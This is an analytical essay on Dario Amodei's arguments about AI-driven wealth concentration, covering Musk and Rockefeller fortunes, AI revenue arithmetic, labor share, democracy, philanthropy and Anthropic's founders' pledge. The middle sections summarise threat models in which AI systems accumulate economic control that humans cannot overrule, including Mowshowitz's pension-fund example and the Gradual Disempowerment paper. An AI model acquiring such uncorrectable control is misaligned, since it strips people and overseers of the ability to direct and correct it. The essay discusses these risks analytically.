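Brown's chart puts US GDP at about $31 trillion in January 2026, so 2% is $620 billion. Rockefeller's share is less certain. Guinness World Records' *Richest person (ever)* gives his peak fortune as $900 million in 1913. CNN Money's *The U.S. wealth scorecard* (1998) cites an American Heritage magazine study that put it at 1/44 of 1913 economic output, or 2.3%. The Library of Congress (2020), relying on Forbes, gives 1.5% for 1937, the year Rockefeller died. *World's richest man ever John D. Rockefeller* (Gross, 2024) also uses 1.5% but converts it to $631 billion today. That amount fits the 1913 share much better, since 1.5% of $31 trillion is $465 billion.

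The 1913 estimate is better. According to Guinness World Records, Rockefeller transferred most of his wealth to his children and his foundation in the 1910s and early 1920s and kept only about $26 million, so the $1.4 billion that Gross reports for 1937 probably includes money he no longer owned. But 1/44 of GDP would have been $705 billion in January 2026, so Musk was only level with Rockefeller when Amodei wrote that Musk was ahead.

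Musk's fortune has changed a lot since then. The Spokesman-Review (2026) reported that Forbes's estimate for March 1, 2026, was $497 billion higher than the year before. According to Stateline's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%*, Musk became the first trillionaire in June, when his rocket and AI company SpaceX began trading. Compton's *Elon Musk loses trillionaire status after tech sell-off erases billions from fortune* (2026) reported that he dropped below $1 trillion less than two weeks later, and Burleigh's *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again* (2026) reported that he was back above it by October. InternetUA's *Ілон Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026) put Forbes's estimate for December 1 at $890 billion, and Bloomberg's estimate, reported in International Business Times' *10 Richest Men In The World* (2026), is almost the same.

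| Date | Musk's fortune | Compared with a GDP of $31 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $342 billion | 1.1% |
| January 2026 | about $700 billion | 2.3% |
| March 2026 | $839 billion | 2.7% |
| October 2026 | just over $1 trillion | 3.2% or slightly more |
| December 2026 | $890 billion | 2.9% |

According to a July 2025 article from the Stone Center (2025), Rockefeller was probably richer than Musk. That was reasonable at the time but out of date within a year. Fortunes held in shares can also shrink quickly. InternetUA reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost $44 billion in the month before December 1, as the company's shares fell by 25%.

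Comparing groups of rich people is more reliable than comparing two men. In *Meet the New Bosses, Worse Than the Old Bosses* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman compares the five richest Americans on a 1918 Forbes list with the 15 richest in 2025, because the population more than tripled in between. The modern group was richer relative to both GDP and total wealth, even before SpaceX's listing. *We Need to Tax Billionaires* (Zucman, 2026) makes a similar adjustment, comparing the four richest households in 1913 with the 19 richest today. By that ratio, one household in 1913 corresponds to almost five now. The five richest people on the December list together had $1.95 trillion, or 6.3% of GDP, nearly three times Rockefeller's share. Amodei's conclusion is therefore better supported than the comparison he used to argue for it.

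### Dividing wealth by GDP

Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that comparing a fortune to GDP mixes a stock (what someone owns on a given day) with a flow (what a country produces in a year). He uses GDP partly because a nation's total wealth is harder to measure, and he is not claiming that Rockefeller owned 2% of the country.

It matters whether a fortune is measured against GDP or against total wealth, because total wealth has grown much faster than GDP. In *Talking Again With Gabriel Zucman* (Krugman, 2026), Zucman puts US household wealth at more than five times GDP, up from 2 to 2.5 times in 1980. A person who owned 0.5% of household wealth then and now would have seen their fortune grow from about 1% of GDP to over 2.5%.

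Musk holds about 0.5% of US household wealth. According to CBS News' *Wealth inequality in America just hit its widest gap*, the top 1% of US households held about $55 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, or 31.7% of the total, which puts the total at about $174 trillion. Rockefeller's fortune was 2.3% of GDP, which would equal Musk's share of wealth if Americans in 1913 owned 4.4 times as much as they produced in a year. If they owned less, Rockefeller still holds the record by this measure.

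Zucman recommends dividing fortunes by total wealth to measure inequality and by GDP to measure influence, since the ratio to GDP shows how much of the country's annual output a fortune could buy. By his figures, the 20 richest Americans own 2.0 to 2.2% of household wealth, which is equal to 12 to 13% of GDP. Amodei is mainly worried about influence, so GDP suits his purpose.

Wages might be an even better basis for comparing influence, because influence often means paying people to do things. Guinness World Records converts Rockefeller's $900 million to $28 billion when adjusting for the price of goods and to $163 billion when adjusting for average pay. Adjusted for pay, Musk could hire more than five times as many people with his $890 billion as Rockefeller could with his fortune.

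### How one company could earn $3 trillion a year

Amodei expects AI to create personal fortunes "well into the trillions". He imagines AI companies, chip makers and perhaps companies that build on AI earning about $3 trillion a year in revenue. His footnote puts the total value of human labor at $60 trillion a year. A company whose AI did 25% of that work at 20% of the human cost would earn $3 trillion ($60 trillion × 0.25 × 0.20).

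The $60 trillion must be the value of labor worldwide, because it is almost twice US GDP. The 25% is also a demanding assumption, because it describes a company with a quarter of the AI market only if AI does all the world's work, including physical work. If AI did half of that work by value, a company with a quarter of the market would earn $1.5 trillion. The table varies both of Amodei's assumptions.

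| Price of AI work, compared with a person's | Company does 5% of all work | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.5 trillion | $3 trillion | $7.5 trillion |
| 20% | $0.6 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $3 trillion |
| 5% | $150 billion | $300 billion | $750 billion |
| 1% | $30 billion | $60 billion | $150 billion |

These figures are based on customers buying no more work when it gets cheaper, which Amodei considers unlikely. With an elasticity of demand of 1, customers would still spend $60 trillion in total, and a company with a quarter of the market would earn $15 trillion. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would earn $6.7 trillion. His estimate is therefore cautious about demand, but it depends on a company being able to keep charging a fifth of a human wage.

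Amodei then values such companies at about $30 trillion, ten times their revenue. If shares sell for 25 times annual profit, that valuation requires a profit margin of 40%. With a margin of 10%, the company would be worth $7.5 trillion. A founder's 5% stake would be worth $1.5 trillion at the higher margin and $375 billion at the lower one, which is less than half of what Musk has now.

Competition could reduce the margin much further. Suppose people charge $100 for a piece of work that AI can do with $5 of computing. A company without close rivals might charge $20, keeping $15 and saving the customer $80. If rivals pushed the price down to $6, the company would keep $1 and the customer would save $94. The revenue of the company in Amodei's footnote would then fall from $3 trillion to $0.9 trillion, and its profit before other costs from $2.25 trillion to $0.15 trillion. At 25 times profit,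 its value would drop from $56 trillion to less than $4 trillion, even though its AI would be doing the same amount of work.

Competition among AI companies would prevent some of the largest fortunes, but it would not necessarily help people who had lost their jobs. The first customers are employers, whose owners keep the savings unless their businesses also face competition. If they do, prices fall for everyone, but people without wages still need some income to benefit. The gain could also go to whoever owned the scarcest input. If AI companies competed fiercely but computing power remained scarce, for example, the profits would move to chip makers and data centers. Trillion-dollar fortunes therefore depend on market power or scarcity somewhere in the supply chain, as well as on how much labor AI replaces.

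### Labor's share and the top wealth shares

US workers already receive an unusually small share of what the economy produces. Nordqvist (2026) reported in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* that labor compensation was 52.9% of the value added by nonfarm businesses in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The final figure was 52.8%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

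A broader measure from the Commerce Department is also at a low. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits are on course to make up less than half of national income this year, for the first time since 1929. The measure covers the whole economy but leaves out the earnings of the self-employed, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates and includes in its own measure. Anthropic's economists start from a workers' share of 60% in their model of the economy to 2030. Because these figures rest on different definitions, tracking changes within one series is more informative than comparing levels across series.

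AI can directly explain little of this decline. Anthropic's economists estimated that 1.4% of work involved AI in mid-2026. Even if all the pay for that work had gone to owners of capital instead, labor's share would have fallen by less than one percentage point. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of labor's share was above 60% for most of the second half of the 20th century, so most of the fall happened before companies could use AI for much. The AI boom may have added to the decline indirectly by raising profits at chip makers and other suppliers.

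Wealth was also becoming more concentrated long before ChatGPT. Stateline reports that the top 1% of Americans held 22.5% of the country's wealth in 1990 and nearly a third at the end of 2025, the highest share the Federal Reserve has recorded since 1989. CBS News reports that the top 1% own about as much as the bottom 90% combined. Zucman says US billionaires held about 1% of national wealth in 1980 and hold about 7% today.

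The world has more than 3,300 billionaires, who together hold $19.7 trillion, according to UBS figures in CNN الاقتصادية's *عدد المليارديرات في العالم 2026.. كم تبلغ ثرواتهم؟* (2026). The *World Inequality Report 2026*, cited in Fortune, found that the richest 56,000 people own more than the poorest four billion.

Zucman attributes much of the increase to policy, citing weaker unions, deregulation and lower taxes, including the fall in the US corporate tax rate from about 50% after the Second World War to 21% since 2018. Lower corporate taxes raise share prices even if companies produce nothing more. If investors pay 20 times after-tax profit, a company with $100 of pre-tax profit is worth $1,000 when the tax rate is 50% and $1,580 when it is 21%. By this account, governments helped create the fortunes Amodei describes, and technology is only one of several causes.

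AI has recently contributed more to wealth concentration. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, cites a Financial Times estimate that AI investment added $550 billion to the wealth of US technology billionaires in 2025. Angelo also reports a February interview in which Amodei said that power in the industry had become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that there was some randomness in who ended up leading the companies. If these leaders owe their positions to luck, the argument that large fortunes encourage useful effort applies less well to them.

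### Could inequality of capital become permanent?

If AI replaced most labor, income would depend mainly on what people owned. If there were no wages and everyone earned the same rate of return on their wealth, the top 1% of Americans would receive about 32% of all income, compared with the roughly 20% that Zucman says they receive now. The bottom 90% would receive another 32%, very unevenly divided, since the poorer half of households own almost nothing. Many people could still be better off than today if the economy had grown several times larger.

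In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that inequality would keep growing if machines could do all the work. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth becomes concentrated when the return on capital is higher than economic growth. Piketty's critics replied that accumulation limits itself because machines need workers. As owners buy more machines, each extra one earns less, while workers become scarcer and their wages rise. Trammell and Patel largely accept this reply for the past, but they think it would fail under full automation because extra machines would no longer need extra workers.

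After that point, a family's wealth would grow at roughly its saving rate multiplied by its return. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and earn 15% a year. One saves 90% of its income and the other 50%, so their wealth grows by 13.5% and 7.5% a year. After 20 years the first family is three times as rich as the second. After 50 years it is 15 times as rich, although the second family's wealth has also grown to 37 times its starting level. But a family that starts with nothing stays at nothing, because it has no wages to save from.

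Rich people may also earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel note that much of the gain from AI goes to investors in private companies, whose shares most people can't buy. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gives ordinary investors access to one such company, but only after its value reached $1.5 trillion.

Their conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that machines can do everything. If a few tasks always need people, as in one of Jones and Tonetti's cases, the old limit on accumulation still applies. Critics who expect such tasks to survive therefore have a good objection for the coming decades, but it would fail if no such tasks remained.

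Another objection is that fortunes rarely last, because owners spend them, divide them among heirs, give them away or lose them in bad investments. Zucman's slides show that the wealth of the world's top 0.0001% grew by 7.5% a year in real terms from 1987 to 2026, three times as fast as average wealth per adult did. But the people in that group kept changing. Of the ten richest people on the December Forbes list, only Rob Walton, of the Walmart family, inherited the source of his fortune.

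This turnover is reassuring only if new people can still become rich. Most of the others on the list started or ran a company, which is a form of work. If AI could find the opportunities, write the software and manage the staff, the owners of existing capital could pay for all of that and would have little need for talented newcomers. Far fewer newcomers might then overtake them. But owners whose chips became obsolete within a few years would have to keep reinvesting successfully, and a rival's better AI could make theirs worthless.

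In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that if 50 million AI geniuses in a data center took part in the economy, they would soon control a growing share of its resources. He therefore thinks we should worry less about which people are rich and more about AIs acquiring wealth and influence. Amodei sets this possibility aside in his section on the economy.

Mowshowitz could be right even if AIs never gain the legal right to own property. A pension fund's AI, for example, might choose the investments, vote the shares and negotiate with other companies' AIs. The pensioners would still legally own everything, but they might not understand the decisions well enough to overrule them, and a fund that insisted on human approval might earn less than its competitors. Figures on who owns wealth would then be a poor guide to who controls it. Mowshowitz's objection would also weaken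 the case for dividing shares in AI companies more equally, since a million small owners could lose control just as easily as one large owner.

### Does democracy depend on people's work?

Amodei fears that citizens could lose their political leverage once the economy no longer needs them. Mowshowitz expects this to happen and doubts that any distribution of wealth could prevent it.

The best-known economic theory of how people won the vote relies on a different kind of leverage, the threat of revolution. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that 19th-century elites gave up power because they feared revolt. Elites could have offered the poor money instead, but everyone knew that the payments might stop once the danger had passed. Extending the vote made the promise of redistribution believable because it let the poor set future policy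 themselves.

Some later evidence supports this theory. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014) that European countries were more likely to widen the franchise after revolutionary events in other countries. But Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) proposed that many British elites wanted a wider franchise because it would make politicians spend more on public services and less on favors. In some cases, people also gained leverage by refusing to work. Belgium adopted universal male suffrage in 1893 during a general strike, although richer and better-educated men received extra votes.

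AI could strengthen or weaken the threat of revolt. Greater inequality makes revolt more attractive. Suppose ordinary people receive 40 of an economy's 100 units of income, a successful revolution would leave them 70, and a failed one would leave them nothing. Revolt then raises their expected income only if its chance of success is above 57%. If AI cuts their income to 10, that threshold falls to 14%. But rulers have always needed soldiers and police who were willing to obey them, and armed machines could reduce the chance of success to almost zero. In this theory, replacing soldiers may therefore endanger democracy more than replacing civilian workers such as accountants.

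States that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test of Amodei's claim, because their governments can earn money without taxing a productive population. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Michael Ross (2001) studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found that becoming more dependent on resources did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took control of oil from foreign companies and began keeping most of the income.

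Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that established institutions can survive when the state no longer depends on its citizens' taxes. The comparison with AI is loose, however, and could make the risk look smaller or larger than it is. Norway still needs its people to run hospitals, schools and most businesses, while a country with a general labor substitute might not. Oil money also goes largely to the state, while profits from AI would go first to private companies that a government could tax.

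Retired people are another reason to doubt that political influence requires economic usefulness. Most produce little that the market pays for, yet they vote at high rates, and politicians are very reluctant to cut their pensions. Their votes matter because courts, officials and the losing party accept election results. Amodei's concern is most convincing as a claim about what would happen if someone powerful refused to accept a result. The population could resist strongly by striking or refusing to pay taxes, but those methods would be much less effective if nobody needed its work or taxes.

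*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how such a decline might happen without a coup or a hostile AI. States look after their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI took over these roles, governments would have less reason to respond to people's wishes, and companies with more money could press for rules that favored further automation. Each step might look sensible by itself. The argument is mostly theoretical, but the paper identifies changes to look for, such as in the share of tax revenue that comes from wages or the share of police work that needs a human officer's consent.

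### What money already buys in politics

The most famous evidence that wealth already shapes US government policy is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They compared 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 with opinion surveys. Once they accounted for what affluent people and interest groups wanted, the views of the average citizen had almost no separate effect on whether a proposal became policy.

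Critics pointed out that the middle class and the affluent usually want the same things. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. When they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Average citizens may therefore often get the policies they want without having much independent power. Gilens and Page's study also provides little evidence about billionaires, because it used people at the 90th percentile of income to represent the affluent.

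This debate poses a problem for Amodei's argument. The economy needed ordinary workers between 1981 and 2002, but if Gilens and Page are right, that need did not give them much say over individual policies. If their critics are right, ordinary people did fairly well because their interests overlapped with those of better-paid people. AI could end that overlap. People at the 90th percentile are mostly professionals who live on their salaries, such as lawyers and consultants, and they might lose influence along with everyone else if income moved to owners of capital.

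Billionaires' direct spending on politics is easier to measure. Krugman cites a New York Times analysis that found 300 billionaires provided 19% of political contributions in the 2024 election. Zucman adds that they can buy media companies and fund think tanks. Large donors have much more to gain from a single political decision than other people do. Fortune reported in October that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had spent $102 million against a proposed California tax on billionaires that could cost him $13 billion. That spending is worthwhile for Brin if it lowers the chance of the tax by at least 0.8 percentage points. Divided among about 39 million Californians, the same $13 billion is about $330 each, so few of them have a reason to spend much supporting the tax.

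Campaign spending doesn't reliably change votes. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no persuasive effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. Spending can matter more in primaries and ballot campaigns, where voters know less about the choices or can't rely on party labels. It can also affect legislation without changing any votes, if a legislator drops a bill to avoid becoming a target.

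### AI companies and the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors have used this method in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. It favors national rules over separate state laws and opposes candidates it thinks would regulate AI too heavily. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, a safety law that Anthropic supported. Meta set aside another $65 million for groups active in state elections.

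In his essay, published on January 26, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always tried to be "a policy actor and not a political one". On February 12, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates from both parties who favor AI safeguards.

Paying to help some candidates win, as Anthropic did, is political activity in the ordinary sense, so Amodei's description of the company no longer fits unless "political" means "partisan". Anthropic can fairly say that it was backing a policy and not a party. It also faced opponents with far more money, and without its donation, legislators might have felt pressure from only one side. The donation also illustrates Amodei's own warning, because twenty million dollars is only about 0.0013% of Anthropic's value at its listing, equivalent to less than $3 for a household with $200,000.

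Amodei offered some evidence that a company can disagree with the government without suffering for it. Anthropic had supported AI regulation and export controls against the administration's wishes, and its valuation still rose more than sixfold in a year. But the rise mainly reflects demand for its products, so it is weak evidence that speaking out did no harm. By May, Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon. Anthropic has the money for such a fight, but a smaller company that depended on government contracts might keep quiet.

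## The record of philanthropy and the founders' 80 percent pledge

Amodei wants wealthy people to give away much of what they own. He complains, without naming anyone, that many of them, especially in technology, have adopted a "cynical and nihilistic attitude" that philanthropy is "inevitably fraudulent or useless". He replies that the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the US government's HIV program, have saved tens of millions of lives.

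### What the skeptics have said

Peter Thiel and Elon Musk are obvious candidates for holding the view Amodei describes, although neither has gone quite that far. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and Palantir, had urged Musk to withdraw from the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give away more than half of their wealth. Thiel warned that Musk's money would otherwise go to left-wing nonprofits chosen by Bill Gates. This misdescribes the pledge, since signers choose their own recipients. But donors can lose control if their foundation outlives them and hires people with different views. Henry Ford II resigned from the Ford Foundation's board in 1976, complaining that it had lost sight of the capitalism that paid for its work. Donors can avoid this by spending the money while they are alive.

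Musk said on a podcast in late 2025 that it is easy to give money away to appear good but very hard to do real good with it. He has also said that MacKenzie Scott's gifts, which Fortune put at $26 billion, "sadly" make the world worse. In a 2022 TED interview, he argued that his companies are philanthropy, if the word means love of humanity.

Evidence supports both of Musk's arguments. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators kept only about 2% of the value their inventions created in the United States between 1948 and 2001, and that nearly all the rest went to consumers. By that estimate, each dollar an innovator earned brought other people about $44 in benefits, which few charities could match. Large gifts can also achieve very little. The Gates Foundation put $212 million into a $575 million project to improve teaching in American schools, and the research organization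 RAND found in 2018 that students there did no better than students in similar schools.

However, giving away shares does not take capital out of a company. If Musk gave a tenth of his SpaceX shares to a charity, SpaceX would still have the same rockets and engineers. He would lose some of his power to finance new companies, which is a real loss if he is unusually good at it. Markets also do little for people who have no money to spend, and the most successful philanthropy has often helped those people. As for the difficulty of giving well, Fortune reported in November 2026 that Musk spends about an hour a week on his $16 billion foundation, and that most of its 2025 giving went to another of his nonprofits.

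### How many lives PEPFAR and the Gates Foundation have saved

President George W. Bush launched the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, or PEPFAR, in 2003, and the United States has spent about $120 billion on it. The State Department credits it with saving 26 million lives. Researchers make such estimates by modeling how many people would have died without the program, which requires them to assume how much treatment other donors and local governments would have provided.

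Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by comparing countries. Eran Bendavid and colleagues (2012) used surveys covering more than 1.5 million adults in 27 African countries. In the nine countries where PEPFAR concentrated its early spending, the odds of an adult dying were about 16% lower than if they had followed the trend in the other 18. That amounts to roughly 740,000 deaths prevented between 2004 and 2008. PEPFAR supported treatment for about two million people at the end of that period and more than 20 million by 2024.

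A rough calculation suggests the official total is at least the right order of magnitude. Adding up the number of people in treatment each year gives about 200 million person-years of treatment. Adults with untreated HIV live around ten years after infection, so without treatment about a tenth of the patients would have died each year, or 20 million people in total. If half the patients would have received drugs from someone else, PEPFAR's treatment saved about 10 million lives. Its prevention work would add to either number.

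Nobody has a comparable estimate for the Gates Foundation alone. Much of its effect comes through organizations it funds jointly with governments, such as Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries. The foundation helped start Gavi with $750 million. Gavi estimates that its programs have prevented more than 20 million future deaths, based on models that compare expected deaths over vaccinated children's lifetimes with and without the vaccines.

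Governments have provided most of Gavi's money. If the foundation contributed a fifth and received proportional credit, its share would be about four million of the lives saved. The foundation may deserve more credit, because Gavi might not exist without its early money, or less, if governments would have paid for the vaccines anyway. Amodei's "tens of millions" is therefore plausible for PEPFAR and the Gates Foundation together but harder to establish for the foundation alone.

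This refutes the view that philanthropy is always useless. But PEPFAR, the better-measured half of Amodei's evidence, is taxpayer-funded, so it supports public spending more directly than private giving.

### What happened when the government cut aid

Public programs also depend on who wins elections. The Trump administration froze foreign aid in January 2025 and by March had canceled 83% of the programs at USAID, the agency that carried out much of PEPFAR's work. Many HIV patients kept receiving treatment under exemptions. UNAIDS, the United Nations program on HIV, estimated in 2025 that a permanent end to US funding would lead to about four million additional AIDS deaths by 2029.

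In *The Lancet*, Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025) projected 14 million additional deaths by 2030 from the cuts to USAID as a whole, including 4.5 million among children under five. They measured how death rates in 133 countries had varied with USAID funding over two decades, then used that relationship to project deaths with most of the funding gone. Their result depends on the assumptions that cutting aid raises death rates as much as adding it lowered them, and that nobody else replaces the lost funding.

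Early estimates suggest that child deaths are rising, but more slowly at first than projected. In December 2025, the Gates Foundation estimated that 4.8 million children under five would die that year, up from 4.6 million in 2024, which would be the first increase this century. Cavalcanti and colleagues' projection averages about 750,000 additional child deaths a year, although the harm could grow as clinics close and supplies run out. The Gates Foundation's figures also come from a model and include the effects of cuts by other countries.

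Private donors can keep giving when a government cuts aid. The Gates Foundation plans to spend about $200 billion by the end of 2045 and then close. But its budget is around $9 billion a year, while the US government spent more than $60 billion a year on foreign aid before the cuts. Coefficient Giving, a funder created by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, raised its commitment to the global health grantmaker GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Even gifts of that size replace only a small part of the aid the US government cut.

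### Philanthropy as unaccountable power

Some critics accept that philanthropy can work but object to the power it gives donors. In *Just Giving* (2018), the political theorist Rob Reich argues that a large foundation lets a wealthy person shape public policy without facing voters or competitors. Parents can vote out a school board whose decisions they dislike, but they could not vote out the Gates Foundation when it funded the failed teaching project.

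Taxpayers also cover part of the cost of large gifts. Suppose a founder owns $100 of stock that cost almost nothing. If the founder sells it, they could owe $23.80 in federal tax and keep $76.20. If they donate it instead, nobody pays that tax, and the deduction can reduce their other taxes by up to $35. The gift can then cost the founder as little as about $41, while the public gives up the other $59 or so without any say over where the money goes. The richest donors often cannot use the whole deduction, because the law limits it to a fraction of their annual income.

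Reich, who does not want to abolish foundations, thinks they can earn their privileges by paying for long experiments that companies and elected officials avoid. The Rockefeller Foundation, for example, spent decades working on yellow fever, and its scientists developed a vaccine in the 1930s.

Amodei praises Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie for feeling a strong obligation to society. Carnegie gave away about 90% of his fortune and paid for more than 2,500 libraries. But many people at the time saw their giving as another form of control. In 1892, Carnegie's managers broke the union at his steel plant in Homestead, Pennsylvania, and at least ten people died in the fighting. Rockefeller asked Congress to charter his foundation, but it never passed the bill, so he turned to New York State in 1913. The next year, about 20 people died when soldiers and company guards attacked a camp of striking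 miners at Ludlow, Colorado. A company controlled by the Rockefellers was fighting the strike, and a federal commission then investigated whether the foundation was serving the family's business interests.

Carnegie's and Rockefeller's gifts did not end the concentration of wealth either. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimate that the richest 0.1% of Americans held about a quarter of the country's wealth in 1929, ten years after Carnegie's death. Their share fell sharply only during the Depression, the Second World War and the period of high taxes that followed. The two men are good examples of rich people who felt an obligation to give, but they are weak evidence that giving balances "the economic scales", as Amodei hopes.

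### The terms of the founders' pledge

Seven people have made the 80% pledge: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. People often call Benjamin Mann a co-founder, but the company's filings do not include him among the seven, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*.

Amodei's January essay refers to 80% of "our wealth", while Anthropic's later stock market filing refers to 80% of each founder's "personal equity in Anthropic", as quoted by Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. The difference is small for now because the founders own little else. Clark's Anthropic stake, for example, made up $23.1 billion of his estimated $23.3 billion fortune, according to Lake (2026), in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*.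 The difference could matter later if the founders sell shares and invest the proceeds elsewhere, since a promise about Anthropic equity may not cover those investments. Clark planned to sell 3.4 million shares in the listing, about 1.4% of his stake.

Neither version has a deadline. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding, and that the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. They could give through charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gives up ownership of the money and can claim the tax deduction immediately, but may take years to recommend where it should go.

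The likely recipients are groups working on global health and AI safety. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's founders and employees have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes where money does the most measurable good, and its supporters favor these two. Gifts to global health have a strong record, but they would do little for American office workers who lost their jobs to AI. Gifts to AI safety could create a conflict of interest, since some of the groups that evaluate Anthropic's models might come to depend on money from its founders.

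### Calculating what the pledge is worth

The founders together held 1.686 billion shares on September 30, 2026, based on the individual holdings listed in the filing. The pledged 80 percent, or 1.348 billion shares, was worth $118 billion at the closing price of $87.64 on November 23, four days after trading began. It would be worth $112 billion at the listing price of $83 and $79 billion at $58.90, the price private investors paid in the spring.

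The result is approximate. The share count includes some stock options, which the founders must pay to exercise, and predates any shares they sold in the listing, but correcting for these would probably change it only slightly. The share price matters much more, since each $1 change alters the value of the pledge by $1.35 billion. The price fell from $111.50 at the opening on November 19 to $87.64 two trading days later, which reduced the pledge's value by $32 billion on paper.

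Employee pledges and Anthropic's matching contributions are separate from the founders' promise. Canelakes reports that about half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation program. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each one pledged by newer employees. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, at $95 a share, and that the company would add about $53 billion. That is an average match of 2.3 shares for each one pledged, so about two thirds of the pledged shares must qualify for the higher rate.

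Anthropic has also put shares into the Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises 50% above a baseline (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The table shows the value of all four at the November 23 price, using TechCrunch's estimates for the staff pledges and the match.

| Source | Shares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | 1,348 million | $118 billion |
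| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $74 billion |
| Staff pledges | about 240 million | $21 billion |
| Company match | about 560 million | $49 billion |
| Total | about 3 billion | $262 billion |

The total is about 18% of the company's shares as of June, close to the roughly 20% that Lake reports from Anthropic. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organizations.

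The founders and employees would give up their own property, but Anthropic matches employees' gifts by issuing new shares, which reduces every other shareholder's percentage of the company. Weinberg describes the cost to investors in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. TechCrunch estimates the match at about 3% of the company. The Public Benefit Fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not an independent charity. Anthropic chose this form so that it could switch between grants to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. It says the fund might help workers harmed by AI, and it has ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations. It has not announced when the fund will start paying out.

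The founders' pledge has grown in value because the company's value has risen. In January, Fortune (2026) put each founder's wealth at $3.7 billion, so 80% of the seven fortunes together was about $21 billion. By late November, the founders' stakes averaged $21 billion each. A founder who gave away 80% of that would keep $4.2 billion, more than the founder's entire fortune in January.

### What the founders have given so far

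Lichtenberg reports that Dario Amodei has transferred 4.6 million shares to donor-advised funds. The shares were worth about $400 million on November 23 and make up roughly 2% of what he has pledged. He no longer owns them but still controls their votes. How much of that money has reached working charities is not publicly known. According to Pollard, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that at least one co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings program for children.

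The founders cannot give away most of their shares yet. They have agreed not to sell or transfer them for up to a year after the November 18 prospectus, although some shares could become available after about six months. The small amount given so far is therefore weak evidence that they will break their pledge. They will have much less reason to delay after November 2027. They could show that they meant the pledge by irrevocably transferring shares to charities, even before deciding how to spend all the money.

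Anthropic itself has also started giving. Canelakes lists $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area and $150 million for Claude Corps, which pays people early in their careers to help nonprofits use AI. The first $500,000 of the Bay Area money has gone to a food bank and three other recipients. Fortune reported in June that at least 400 organizations hosting Claude Corps participants will each receive $10,000 and free Claude credits. The program therefore also brings Anthropic new users. These amounts are separate from the $200 million for research on jobs and from Anthropic's political donations to Public First Action, which reached $40 million this year.

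### Wealth without power, or power without wealth

Amodei writes that the people leading AI's economic boom should give away "both their wealth and their power", but the pledge covers only wealth. A company the founders organized holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no right to profits, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Founders can continue to help decide how that share votes as long as they keep 2% of the ordinary voting shares they held at the listing. Sataua points out that they could therefore give away 98% of their stakes and still take part.

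The founders' control is limited by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and can appoint a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, because they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

A reasonable defense of this arrangement is that if the founders gave up their votes, investors who cared only about profit might gain control and weaken the company's safety work. But a founder of almost any AI company could make a similar case for staying in charge. The arrangement shows that someone can easily give away a fortune and still keep the position that made it politically important.

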